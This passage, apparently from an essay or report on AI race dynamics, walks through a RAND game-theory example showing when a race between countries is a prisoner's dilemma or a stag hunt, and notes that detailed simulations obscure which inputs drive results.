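In the RAND example with a cost of 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever winning is worth more than 60, so people can disagree about whether it is worth 100 or 1,000 and still agree about which game they are in. But if winning is worth 100, the race becomes a stag hunt once a country that chooses the slower pace has more than a 37.5% chance of beating a rival that races. A government that accepted the other numbers would need to find out how much a slower pace would reduce its chance of winning. A simulation that included every agency, company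 and data centre might look more realistic, but it would be much harder to tell which inputs had produced the answer.
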